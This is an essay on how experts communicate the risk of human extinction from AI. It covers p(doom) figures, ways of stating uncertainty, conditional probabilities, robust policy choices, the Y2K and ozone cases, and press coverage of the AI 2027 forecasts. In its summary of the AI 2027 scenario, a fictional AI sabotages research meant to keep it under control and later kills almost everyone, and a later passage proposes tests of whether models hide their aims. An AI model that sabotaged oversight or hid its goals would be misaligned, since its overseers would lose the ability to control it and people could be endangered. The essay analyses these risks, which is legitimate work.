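Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, reply that decisions imply odds even when nobody states them. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would certainly prevent a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. A government that weighs only the money and refuses to pay is acting as if the chance of catastrophe were below 1 in 1,000. The Doom Debates podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accused Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding the basics of the Bayesian view.

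In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage gave this reply a formal basis by proving that anyone whose choices between bets obey certain rules of consistency has exactly one set of probabilities. Ellsberg's players break those rules, but people may not want to defend such choices. Cooke mentions a study in which business executives willingly corrected their inconsistencies when somebody pointed them out.

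The reply shows only that a government refusing the precaution puts the chance below 0.1 percent, which could mean 0.05 percent or one in a billion. A person's odds can also be consistent without giving other people a reason to accept them. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree that one-off events can in principle be given probabilities, but they deny that a probability with so little support can justify restricting people's freedom.

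But the reply exposes a weakness in their position. Narayanan and Kapoor write that policies restricting AI development are "likely to increase" existential risk, which is itself a probability judgement with no reference class, theory or record to support it. They want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and a reader commenting on the essay made a similar objection by asking whether those policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high. In a footnote, they put the burden of proof on whoever wants the restrictions. Many people share that principle, but it is a moral one and doesn't follow from ignorance of the odds.

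Narayanan and Kapoor have kept to their view since. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight Institute, they added that it is also uncertain whether a given policy would raise or lower the risk. For example, keeping powerful AI in a few hands might prevent a catastrophe, or it might mean that one leak or failure endangers everyone. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they warned policymakers against "the false comfort of prediction". Their May 2026 essay for the Knight Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, doesn't rule out precautionary restrictions but argues that they need a stronger justification than ordinary rules do.

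### Between a number and silence

Someone who can't defend "10 percent" may still be able to defend a less exact claim. In 2005 the climate researchers Kandlikar, Risbey and Dessai proposed a scale for this. A speaker starts at the top, with a probability for every possible value of some quantity, and moves down until they reach a claim they can justify. They have to give their reasons at whatever level they stop. The levels below the top could look like this for AI:

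| Level | What the speaker can defend | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds | A range that is probably right | "Between 1 and 30 percent" |
| Order of magnitude | A very rough size | "Closer to 1 in 10 than 1 in 100" |
| Expected trend | A direction of change | "The danger is growing as AI becomes more capable" |
| Ambiguous trend | Good arguments for both directions | "Releasing powerful models openly could raise or lower the danger" |
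| Effective ignorance | Only weak arguments for any answer | "I don't know what a superintelligence would do" |

The researchers meant the bounds to have about a 10 percent chance of being wrong. That makes sense for a temperature because someone will eventually measure it. A speaker who says the probability of extinction is "between 1 and 30 percent" can only mean that they would be surprised if new evidence or arguments moved their estimate outside that range, since nobody will ever measure that probability.

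Combining probability ranges in a chain of reasoning widens them in relative terms. If a speaker gives a 10 to 50 percent chance that superintelligence arrives this century, and a 10 to 50 percent chance that it then kills everyone, the combined range is 1 to 25 percent. The top of each original range is 5 times the bottom, but the top of the combined range is 25 times the bottom. Cooke would ask the speaker which parts of each range are more likely. He finds words even worse than ranges for chains of reasoning. If six statements each have an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all six are true could be anything from 0 to 80 percent, depending on how they are related. A listener who hears that every step of an argument about AI has "high confidence" may not realize that the conclusion could still be unlikely.

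The IPCC, the UN's climate panel, gives separate ratings for likelihood and for confidence, which depends on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. It once defined "high confidence" as at least an 8 in 10 chance of being correct. The IPCC stopped attaching numbers to confidence after a 2010 review criticized the two numerical scales as confusing. Ellsberg's urns show why a second rating is useful. Someone with no reason to favour either colour might say red has a 50 percent chance in both urns, but have high confidence in that figure only for Urn A.

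Kandlikar and his colleagues objected that the two ratings can contradict each other. It makes little sense to say that there is a 99 percent chance of rain and then express low confidence in the forecast. Similarly, anyone who calls extinction "exceptionally unlikely", which means less than 1 percent on the IPCC's scale, is claiming to be nearly certain that it won't happen, so they can't easily add that they have low confidence. But "about 10 percent, with low confidence" is reasonable, because listeners can infer that new evidence could easily change the estimate.

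The IPCC has also warned about an extreme outcome without giving a probability. In 2021 it wrote that a sea-level rise approaching 2 metres by 2100, under very high emissions, "cannot be ruled out due to deep uncertainty in ice-sheet processes". The warning specifies the outcome, the date, the condition and the reason for the doubt. A warning about AI could do the same, although readers can't tell from "cannot be ruled out" whether the chance is 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000.

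Another option is to describe a scenario without saying how likely it is. Marcus imagines criminals who bet on a fall in share prices and then use AI to shut down America's power grid. In his scenario, the United States wrongly blames Russia, and the conflict escalates into war. A story like this shows people how a catastrophe could happen and where someone might prevent it. However, people often find detailed stories more believable, even though every added detail makes a story less probable. Presenting several different scenarios, including some that end well, would make listeners less likely to mistake one for a forecast.

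### Policies for many futures

A speaker can also recommend a policy that works reasonably well whoever is right about the odds. Robert Lempert and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed a method called robust decision making to find such policies. Analysts usually agree on probabilities first and then choose the policy with the best expected result. Lempert's team starts with the policies and uses a computer model to test each one under hundreds or thousands of assumptions. They look for what the failures have in common, improve the policy and test it again. They then ask how likely the conditions for failure would have to be to make another policy better.

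A small example with invented losses shows how this can help people who disagree about AI:

| Policy | Loss if AI stays under control | Loss if people lose control |
|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 0 | 100 |
| Better monitoring and defences | 5 | 35 |
| Ban on more capable AI | 30 | 10 |

In hindsight, another choice is always better than monitoring and defences, but never by much. Monitoring and defences have the lowest expected loss if the chance of losing control is between about 7 and 50 percent. Someone who puts the chance at 10 percent can therefore support the same policy as someone who puts it at 40 percent, without either having to defend an exact number.

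Aryeh Englander, a doctoral student whose approach Marcus describes, recommends starting with these thresholds. If every plausible estimate falls between the same two thresholds, refining the probability won't change the decision. But an opponent can still dispute the losses in the table. Someone who thinks losing control would be ten times worse would reject "no new rules" at a much lower probability. The method also can't test a policy against a danger nobody thought to include.

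Narayanan and Kapoor's preferred policies fit this approach fairly well. They recommend, for example, better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which would help against biological attacks whether or not AI was involved. But in *AI as Normal Technology* they admit that some of their other proposals, such as promoting competition through open releases of AI models, could make a superintelligence harder to control. Those proposals rely on the assumption that AI will remain a fairly normal technology.

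People with opposite forecasts can sometimes agree on what to do. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) reports that the two camps in its title share many near-term policy priorities, although *AI 2027* describes superintelligence arriving within a few years. A warning that includes a policy both camps support gives people something to back while the experts argue. Waiting for them to agree would delay action, and *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI policy, points out that delay has its own risks.

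### How audiences react to ambiguity and conflict

Experts who don't know the odds can present their ignorance as a wide range that they all accept, or as an open disagreement. In three studies reported in *Conflict aversion*, Smithson (1999) found that people generally preferred two sources that agreed on an ambiguous message to two equally believable sources that contradicted each other, even when the messages were equally informative. People also thought the conflicting sources were less credible. *Decision making under conflictive uncertainty*, a later work from the Australian National University, suggests that this loss of credibility may partly explain why people avoid options on which sources conflict.

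These results suggest that two experts who say "0.01 percent" and "20 percent" would lose more trust than two who both say "somewhere between 0.01 and 20 percent". But Smithson found that when the outcome was bad, people were almost evenly split between preferring experts who disagreed and preferring experts who agreed on a range. Audiences may therefore have no clear preference when the outcome is extinction.

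People's reaction to disagreement also depends on what they compare it with. In *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information*, participants chose between a small certain sum and a larger uncertain one. They reacted the same way whether the chance of winning was given as a range or as two conflicting figures, such as 25 and 75 percent. When they had to choose between a range and conflicting figures, they overwhelmingly avoided the conflicting figures. *Preference Reversal in Informationally-Conflicted Decisions* (Dan, Sanghvi and Levy, 2023) describes a similar design with a certain $5 and uncertain prizes of up to $120. Someone who reads that AI experts disagree usually has no agreed range to compare this with, so the disagreement may do less damage than Smithson's results suggest.

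Other experiments found that people make more pessimistic estimates when experts disagree than when experts are vague, perhaps because the worst estimate seems the safest. If experts argue publicly about extinction, people could therefore become both more worried about AI and less trusting of the experts.

None of this justifies experts pretending to agree. Yann LeCun doesn't think the chance of extinction might be 20 percent, so a joint statement that it lies "between 0.01 and 20 percent" would misrepresent him. Experts who disagree can at least explain why, so that listeners don't conclude that one side must be incompetent or lying.

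### Three public warnings

In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including Geoffrey Hinton and Sam Altman, signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety. It says "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places this priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war" (quoted in Brookings, *Are AI existential risks real*).

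The statement names an outcome and a priority but gives no probability, range, trend or deadline. People who put the chance of extinction at 1 percent and at 50 percent could both sign it, so the public saw experts agreeing, though a list of their estimates would have shown them in conflict. Even Narayanan and Kapoor, who strongly disagree with the statement, called it "admirably blunt" and preferred it to pseudo-precise numbers. But it was so short that readers had to guess at what it left out. Fortune (2023) described the signatories as calling for "urgent regulation of AI", which the sentence doesn't mention. A second sentence could have said that the signatories disagreed about the likelihood and named one measure they all supported.

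The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al.) had more than 100 contributors and an advisory panel with nominees from 29 countries. It cautions that experts' views on how likely people are to lose control of AI "vary widely", according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. It also finds that current systems lack the capabilities for a full loss of control but are improving in relevant areas, according to AI Governance Tracker's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

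This combines an open disagreement about the probability with a trend that the contributors could defend. The trend is more useful because later tests can confirm or refute it. "Vary widely" could describe estimates from 1 to 10 percent or from nearly 0 to nearly 100 percent, and experiments suggest that a numerical range would reduce trust less than a vague mention of uncertainty. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources notes that the report makes no policy recommendations, so a worried reader would have to look elsewhere for advice on what to do.

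Hinton's comment on Evan Hubinger's "more than 10 percent" is the hardest of the three to interpret. Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that 10 percent was "not unreasonable", but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate" (Harford quotes both remarks). Both remarks can be true if 10 percent is one of many figures that nobody can rule out, along with 2 and 30 percent.

A journalist can quote either half of Hinton's statement on its own. The first half makes him sound as if he has checked and confirmed Hubinger's estimate, and the second as if he has no opinion. "Nobody can calculate this, and I couldn't rule out 2 percent or 30" would be harder to misquote, if that is what he meant.

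## Chances that depend on what people do

One person can truthfully put the risk of extinction at both 80 percent and 20 percent. Imagine a speaker who thinks there is a 25 percent chance that somebody builds superintelligence with present methods this century, and an 80 percent chance that everyone dies if they do. Otherwise, the speaker sees almost no risk from AI. To get the overall chance, the law of total probability multiplies the risk in each case by the probability of that case and adds the results. Counting "almost no risk" as zero gives:

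P(extinction) = 0.80 × 0.25 + 0 × 0.75 = 0.20

The 20 percent is the risk of extinction after the speaker has allowed for what people will probably do, and it is the most that any new policy could remove. The 80 percent shows how much that risk depends on the decision to build. A treaty that cut the chance of building from 25 to 15 percent would cut the risk of extinction from 20 to 12 percent.

A second speaker might reverse the figures, putting the chance that somebody builds superintelligence at 80 percent and the chance that it then kills everyone at 25 percent. The overall risk is again 20 percent, but a treaty that takes ten points off the chance of building it now removes only 2.5 points of risk, while safety research that takes ten points off the chance that it kills everyone removes 8. Both speakers would give an interviewer the same p(doom), but if the two ten-point reductions were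 equally hard to achieve, the first speaker should favour the treaty and the second the research.

This arithmetic assumes that building superintelligence would itself cause the extra risk. If somebody rushes ahead with present methods, that may be a sign that governments are careless about dangerous technology in general. Stopping that project would then reduce the risk by less than calculated.

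### Figures that already include a response

A single p(doom) figure usually includes a guess about how the public and governments will react. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make this guess explicit in *AI Survival Stories*. They list four ways humanity could survive: building very powerful AI proves too hard, people ban it, the AI's goals turn out to be harmless enough, or people reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. They calculate p(doom) by multiplying the chances that each of these fails, given that the earlier ones have failed, because humanity is doomed only if all four fail.

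One of their imaginary forecasters gives the four a 5, 30, 20 and 10 percent chance of success. The chance of destruction is then 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 48 percent. (Destruction here includes near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy, over the next few thousand years.) Without the 30 percent chance of a ban, it would be 68 percent. A forecaster who came to expect a ban would therefore lower their p(doom) even if they had learned nothing new about AI, and a journalist might report that the technology had become safer.

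*Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, a LessWrong post, therefore recommends giving at least two figures: the risk if people build superintelligence soon with present techniques, and the risk all things considered. A commenter objected that techniques will have changed by the time anyone builds superintelligence, so the first figure could greatly overstate the danger. The commenter also expected people to quote that figure as a forecast of where the world is heading.

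That has happened to the conditional title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's full sentence, which *Book Review* quotes, also requires that the builder use "anything remotely like current techniques" and something like the present understanding of AI. A reader could accept that sentence and still expect to survive superintelligence if they believe the methods will improve first.

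Yudkowsky and Soares explain on their website that the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* doesn't express complete certainty. They compare it to shouting "Don't drink that! You'll die!" at a friend who is raising a vial of poison (If Anyone Builds It's *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*). The warning assumes that the friend can still choose not to drink. But Reason's review, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, says they believe it is inevitable both that research will produce superintelligent machines and that the machines will kill everyone. The second claim only slightly overstates their belief, but the first turns their condition, "if anyone builds it", into a prediction, even though the same review describes the book as a proposal to outlaw the research.

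### Fate and the easy way out

An unconditional probability can make the outcome sound beyond people's control. A commenter on King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* complained that p(doom) creates "a sense of fatalistic futility", as if it were a constant of physics that people could measure but not change.

The psychologist Steven Pinker has a similar worry about predictions of doom in general. *A detailed critique of one section of Steven Pinker's* chapter on existential threats quotes a passage in which he cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Most respondents who thought our way of life would probably end within a century agreed that the future looks so grim that people have to focus on looking after themselves. But gloomy people may simply agree with gloomy statements, so this doesn't show that forecasts make people selfish.

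A conditional number has the opposite weakness, because listeners can dismiss it by denying the condition. Someone who thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that anyone builds superintelligence can accept the 80 percent and still put the overall risk at 0.08 percent. Someone who thinks superintelligence is certain will hear the 80 percent as a risk that nobody can change. Borretti (2026), in *On Inevitability*, argues that many people wrongly believe superintelligence is inevitable, and that this belief causes much bad debate about AI.

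Speakers can avoid most of this problem by giving the conditional probability, the overall probability and the chance that the condition is met. A speaker could say, "If companies build superintelligence with today's methods, I think there's an 80 percent chance that everyone dies. I think there's a 25 percent chance that they will build it that way, so my overall figure is 20 percent, and a treaty could lower it." This is too long for most headlines, but listeners who disagree can tell which number they dispute.

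Another commenter on King's essay doubted that splitting one guess into two would persuade anybody. The commenter thought the Doomsday Clock, on which scientists show how close humanity is to disaster, had worked because everyone understood it as a plea to politicians to change course, not as a real probability.

Yudkowsky would rather ask people what minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. This focuses on human choices, but commenters on the LessWrong post pointed out that it leaves open whose policy it would be, and that any policy leaves some risk. An interviewer could avoid both problems by asking for the risk first with no new laws and then under a particular treaty. The difference between the two answers is the speaker's estimate of how much the treaty would reduce the risk.

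### An audience at Harvard

In March 2026 Soares gave a talk about the book at Harvard University to about 180 people. He spoke for 13 minutes, discussed the arguments with Greg Kestin of the physics department, who raised counterarguments, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports attendees' answers, before and after the event, to AI Impacts' question about extinction or severe disempowerment, with the added assumption that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Among the 89 people whose two answers the researchers could match, the median rose from 50 to 70 percent.

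The change was smaller than this suggests. People chose from seven ranges, and the median moved up by one range, from "40–60%" to "60–80%". The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Fifty-four people kept the same answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. Newcomers changed their answers most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them, but these numbers are too small to mean much.

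The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and about half of those present aren't in the matched sample. There was no comparison group, and the second survey came straight after the event, so nobody knows whether the change lasted. Soares is also one of the survey's two authors. The answers were anonymous, but people may still have felt some pressure to agree with what they had just heard. The survey is decent evidence that an hour of argument can shift newcomers' views for an evening, but it provides very little evidence about the public.

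The 70 percent is also conditional. The assumption excludes laws and treaties, but not the companies' own precautions or the chance that superintelligence proves too hard to build. A respondent who expected strict laws could have answered 70 percent and had an overall p(doom) of 10 percent. Because every respondent saw the same wording, the survey can't show how much the assumption raised the answers.

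The results are weak evidence against the worry about fatalism. After the talk, 85 percent strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, up from 73 percent. If higher estimates had made people give up, agreement should have fallen. But agreeing takes no effort, and people had just read in the question that somebody could intervene.

### Warnings that look false because they worked

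A warning that leads people to prevent a disaster can look like a false alarm afterwards, because no one sees what would have happened without it. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, lists the Y2K computer bug among the predictions of catastrophe that proved wrong, but others think hard work prevented a catastrophe.

Early programmers saved memory by storing years as two digits, so computers could mistake 2000 for 1900. The world spent as much as $500 billion on the problem, and very little went wrong. The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour* recounts that supporters of the effort took this as proof that it had worked, while sceptics called it a costly policy failure.

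John Koskinen, who coordinated the American government's preparations, had said the world as people knew it would have ended if nobody had done more than they had by about the start of 1998. Countries that did little come close to testing this claim. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) points to Italy, whose official Y2K body first met in February 1999 and which worked only on critical systems. Italy had no serious failures, and unprepared small businesses and schools elsewhere had few. Quiggin, an economist, had been a public sceptic before the date, so he had a reputation to defend, but the comparison is good.

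The American council replied that such countries were less dependent on computers or had borrowed American solutions. Lower dependence is a weak explanation for Italy, which had computers everywhere. Borrowing is a better explanation than Quiggin allows, because a company that corrects its software for American customers can send the same correction to Italian ones. The council also said that small firms had fixed faults without telling anyone. In surveys before the date, over 70 percent of companies had reported Y2K glitches that the public never noticed.

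Chips hidden inside equipment such as lifts provide a better test, because repairing them often meant replacing the equipment. Before 2000 the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, reported expert estimates that 1 to 3 percent of such systems would fail. With as many as 25 billion chips, that meant 250 to 750 million failures. Nothing on that scale happened, and repairs can't explain why, so this part of the warning was almost certainly wrong.

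The millennium bug was real. The Gambia had major problems on the night, according to Rankin in *Rankin On Thursday*, and an American spy satellite stopped working for a few days (The Irish Times' *An epic global disaster that failed to materialise*). Repairs probably prevented a good deal of trouble in old central computers, but the evidence doesn't show that they saved civilization. In *The Millennium Bug*, published three weeks before the date, the computer scientist Anderson (1999) examined the systems at Cambridge University and gave reasons not to panic. This assessment is stronger evidence than an explanation made in January because it was published before the outcome was known.

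The evidence that prevention worked is much stronger for the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage it. British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which led to a phase-out of CFCs. The amount of CFCs in the air later peaked and began to fall, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. In 2009 a team led by Paul Newman at NASA simulated a world in which CFC production had kept growing by 3 percent a year, and found that about two-thirds of the ozone would be gone by 2065. No one can check that result directly, but the simulation relies on chemistry that scientists have tested in the laboratory and observed over Antarctica.

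Neither kind of evidence would be available if people prevented extinction by AI. A superintelligence that killed everyone would kill people in prepared and unprepared countries alike, so no country could serve as a comparison the way Italy did. No one has equations for a superintelligence's behaviour as reliable as those for ozone.

Successful prevention could make a later disaster more likely. Cappelen and colleagues imagine an AI system in 2030 that could destroy a small city. A safety technology stops it, so nobody sees a reason to halt development, and in 2040 a more powerful system gets past the technology and destroys humanity.

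### The other prevention paradox

During the COVID-19 pandemic, people often used "prevention paradox" to mean the mistake of thinking precautions were unnecessary because little harm followed. A better name is the preparedness paradox, because the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose had already given "prevention paradox" another meaning in 1981. Rose's paradox is that a measure can benefit a population greatly but each participant very little. For example, most people who wear a seat belt on a given day would have got home safely without it.

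Rose's paradox arises because many people at low risk can produce more cases than a few people at high risk. In the figures Rose used for Down's syndrome, mothers under 30 had a risk of 0.7 per 1,000 births but accounted for 51 percent of cases because they had so many of the babies. Mothers aged 40 and over had a far higher risk but accounted for 13 percent.

The two paradoxes discourage prevention for different reasons. In Rose's paradox, people see too little benefit to themselves, even if everyone agrees that prevention works. Statisticians can count the deaths that seat belts prevent, because crashes happen every day. In the preparedness paradox, people doubt that there was a danger. Warnings about AI mainly face the second problem, since the only evidence of success might be that nothing happened.

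### Saying beforehand what would count

If a warner can call every quiet year a success, the warning is impossible to refute. Quiggin noticed this about Y2K, where officials could always attribute a lack of problems to their own repairs. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make a similar charge against Yudkowsky and Soares in their title. A warner can answer it by announcing in advance which outcomes would count against which number. For the speaker with the 80 and 25 percent, the announcement might look like this:

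| What happens this century | The 25% chance of building | The 80% chance of extinction if built |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligence, with or without a ban | Fits, but is weak evidence | Untested |
| Somebody builds it with very different methods, and people are fine | Fits, but is weak evidence | Untested |
| Somebody builds it with present methods, and people are still in control ten years later | Looks too low | Looks much too high |

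If a ban held, the policy would have succeeded, but the speaker couldn't claim that this proved the 80 percent right. The last row describes a clear error. The speaker had given survival a 20 percent chance in that case. If a sceptic had given it 99 percent, an observer who had trusted the two equally should now favour the sceptic by about five to one.

Waiting for superintelligence to find out whether the warning was right is dangerous, so a useful announcement would also include tests that can be done sooner. The speaker could promise to halve the 80 percent if, by 2030, independent researchers can reliably tell when a model is hiding its aims. Companies could also run the same model in isolation with a safeguard on and off, and publish how often it attempts something dangerous in each case. If the attempts are frequent without the safeguard and rare with it, the safeguard explains the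 lack of incidents. If they are rare in both cases, the warning was probably wrong about that model.

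## Forecast dates and what happens when they pass

Anyone who sets a deadline for such tests needs some idea of when powerful AI will arrive. Forecasters call an estimate of this an AI timeline. The name suggests a schedule, but a timeline is a set of probabilities spread over many years. An invented forecaster's timeline might look like this:

| Year powerful AI arrives | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 | 2032 | 2033 | Later or never |
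|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 15% | 12% | 10% | 8% | 6% | 5% | 4% | 40% |

The most likely year, or mode, is 2027. The median is 2031, the year in which the cumulative probability of powerful AI passes 50 percent. The 10th percentile is also 2027, and the 90th is some time after 2033, perhaps a century after. This forecaster could honestly give either 2027 or 2031 as their date, though they think there is an 85 percent chance that 2027 will pass without powerful AI.

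Suppose 2027 passes without the event and the forecaster learns nothing else. The remaining probabilities must now add up to 100 percent, so each of them grows, and the median moves from 2031 to 2033. An audience could easily take a two-year shift after only one year for an excuse, but it follows from the arithmetic alone.

Real timelines can have much longer tails. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In the group's January 2026 forecasts for superintelligence, his 10th percentile was 2027 and his 90th was 2195. His colleague Eli Lifland's were 2028 and 2165. Lifland explained the long tail in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). AI companies have been adding chips and staff very quickly, and he expects that growth to slow a lot in the 2030s. If superintelligence hasn't arrived by then, he thinks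 it could take a long time.

### What "AI 2027" predicted

The best-known dated forecast about AI is *AI 2027*, a story Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025 about how they thought the next few years might go. In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain leads the field. By early 2026, its AI makes its software research 50% faster. In early 2027, the AI can do nearly all of the company's coding, and China steals the model. The AI systems then design better successors, and within about a year the successors far surpass people at every kind of thinking.

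Staff notice signs that the AI is sabotaging research meant to keep it under control, and somebody leaks a memo on the evidence to the New York Times. A committee of officials and executives has to decide whether to slow down. In one ending they carry on, robots build more robots, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other they slow down for a few months, switch to a safer design and survive, partly by luck. The authors thought the first ending more likely.

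The authors never said they expected all this in 2027. When they began writing, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the group defines as AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. By publication, his median had moved to 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, but 2027 was still about the most likely single year. *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander's announcement on Astral Codex Ten, suggested treating the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about four in five futures would be slower.

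Few people who see a date in a title check which percentile of the forecast it represents. Lifland told AXRP that the name "AI 2027" was one reason people focused on the date more than the group had expected. In November 2025 the authors added a note to the introduction explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were later.

### How the press reported the dates

At the end of 2025 the group published a new forecasting model (AI Futures Project, *AI Futures Model*, 2025). The Guardian reported it in January under the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The Irish Examiner's version, *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, said the authors now expected AI to code by itself in the early 2030s, "as opposed to 2027", and gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence.

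Newspapers compared two different kinds of date. 2027 was the old most likely year, while the new dates were the model's output with every setting at its median. Those settings were Lifland's, but newspapers attributed the result to Kokotajlo. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists these errors outlet by outlet. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved by two to three years, from 2028 to December 2030. The group accepted some of the blame because it hadn't displayed its old medians or its new most likely years very prominently.

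Other coverage got the event wrong. *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), a blog's copy of a story from the business magazine Inc., began by saying that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027. In the scenario, the extinction doesn't begin until 2030, and it happens in only one ending. The article left out all the conditions the extinction depends on. Lifland thinks there is a less than 50 percent chance that an AI with harmful goals would kill everyone even if it could, and says many of his co-authors were close to 50 percent when they wrote the scenario.

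eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* was more careful about the old date, reporting that 2027 had never been a certainty. But it too noted that the update, unlike the scenario, didn't predict when AI might destroy humanity. A reader could conclude that the authors had withdrawn a prediction of extinction, when they had only revised the dates at which AI might reach certain abilities.

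### The dates move back again

Within three months of those headlines, the forecasts began to move the other way.

| When | Milestone | Kokotajlo's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | Median 2028 |
| August 2025 | AGI | Median end of 2029 |
| January 2026 | AGI | Median December 2030 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2028, previously late 2029 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 |
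| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |

The rows do not form a single series because the milestones differ. An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher is defined the same way, but for the company's human researchers, and AGI is harder still. The April change comes from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Since August, the forecasts have been conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. The AI Futures Project admits that it had not previously settled whether its forecasts allowed for a government slowdown.

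The newest update came on 10 November 2026, after METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the tests were, according to the Chinese news report *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026). METR guessed that AI now caused about 80 percent of the extra speed.

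Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level reached five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. Less than three months before, a speed-up that large had less than a 4 percent chance even in Kokotajlo's model. All the authors now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down much, and they give AGI a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028.

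Other forecasters moved in the same direction, but not always as far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent and worried that some people were treating a possibility as the baseline. He also thought that anyone who believed Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts of their own progress should have changed their forecast months earlier.

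Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, first endorsed METR's findings and then had doubts. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made their own work up to 12 times faster. Tadepalli calculated that even a sevenfold gain would imply that the company would rather fire 98 percent of its researchers than give up its best models, which he found not credible. When OpenAI's researchers were asked directly what they would trade for the latest AI, their answers implied a gain of about 1.3 times. He also objects that AI that automates AI research may still get stuck on everything else, and METR's report doesn't address that.

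The November forecast puts its authors' credibility at much greater risk than the scenario did. Early in 2026 Kokotajlo gave AGI about a 20 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2027. Suppose a sceptic said 2 percent, and an observer trusted the two equally. If AGI doesn't arrive by then, the observer should favour the sceptic by only about 6 to 5. Now suppose that "likely" in the November forecast means a 70 percent chance of a superhuman AI researcher, and a sceptic says 20. If 2027 passes with neither a slowdown nor such a researcher, the same observer should favour the sceptic by 8 to 3. Newspapers that reported a failed prophecy in January 2026 were two years too early, but the November forecast may still fail.

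### Whether false alarms cost belief

In experiments reported in his 1984 book *Cry Wolf*, the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz told volunteers that they would get an electric shock, called it off, and then threatened them again. The second threat produced weaker physical signs of fear. But unlike people who hear about AI, the volunteers had no source of information except the experimenter.

Tornado warnings are a better test, because about three in four are false alarms and the rate varies from place to place. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that similar tornadoes killed and injured more people where false alarms were more common. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm rate went with 12 to 29 percent more deaths. This suggests that people had stopped taking cover, although places with many false alarms may differ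 in other ways.

A later study found no such effect. JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues surveyed 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States and reported in 2019 that a county's actual false-alarm rate did not predict whether people said they took shelter. Residents also didn't know the rate, and thought warnings were more accurate than they were. Deaths are stronger evidence than self-reports, so the earlier result deserves some weight, but the effect is evidently less reliable than the fable suggests.

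An experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn is more useful for deciding how to word a forecast. Participants decided night after night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice from a computer. They followed the advice less when it had given many false alarms, and slightly reducing the number of false alarms made no significant difference. When the advice included the probability of frost, people followed it more and made better decisions, presumably because a mild night after a forecast of "30 percent" doesn't look like a mistake.

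Climate campaigners have a longer record of missed dates. David Rode and Paul Fischbeck collected 79 predictions of climate catastrophe made since 1970, and 48 of the dates had passed by the end of 2020. They worry that such failures damage trust in climate science, but a count of failed predictions doesn't measure whether anyone lost trust.

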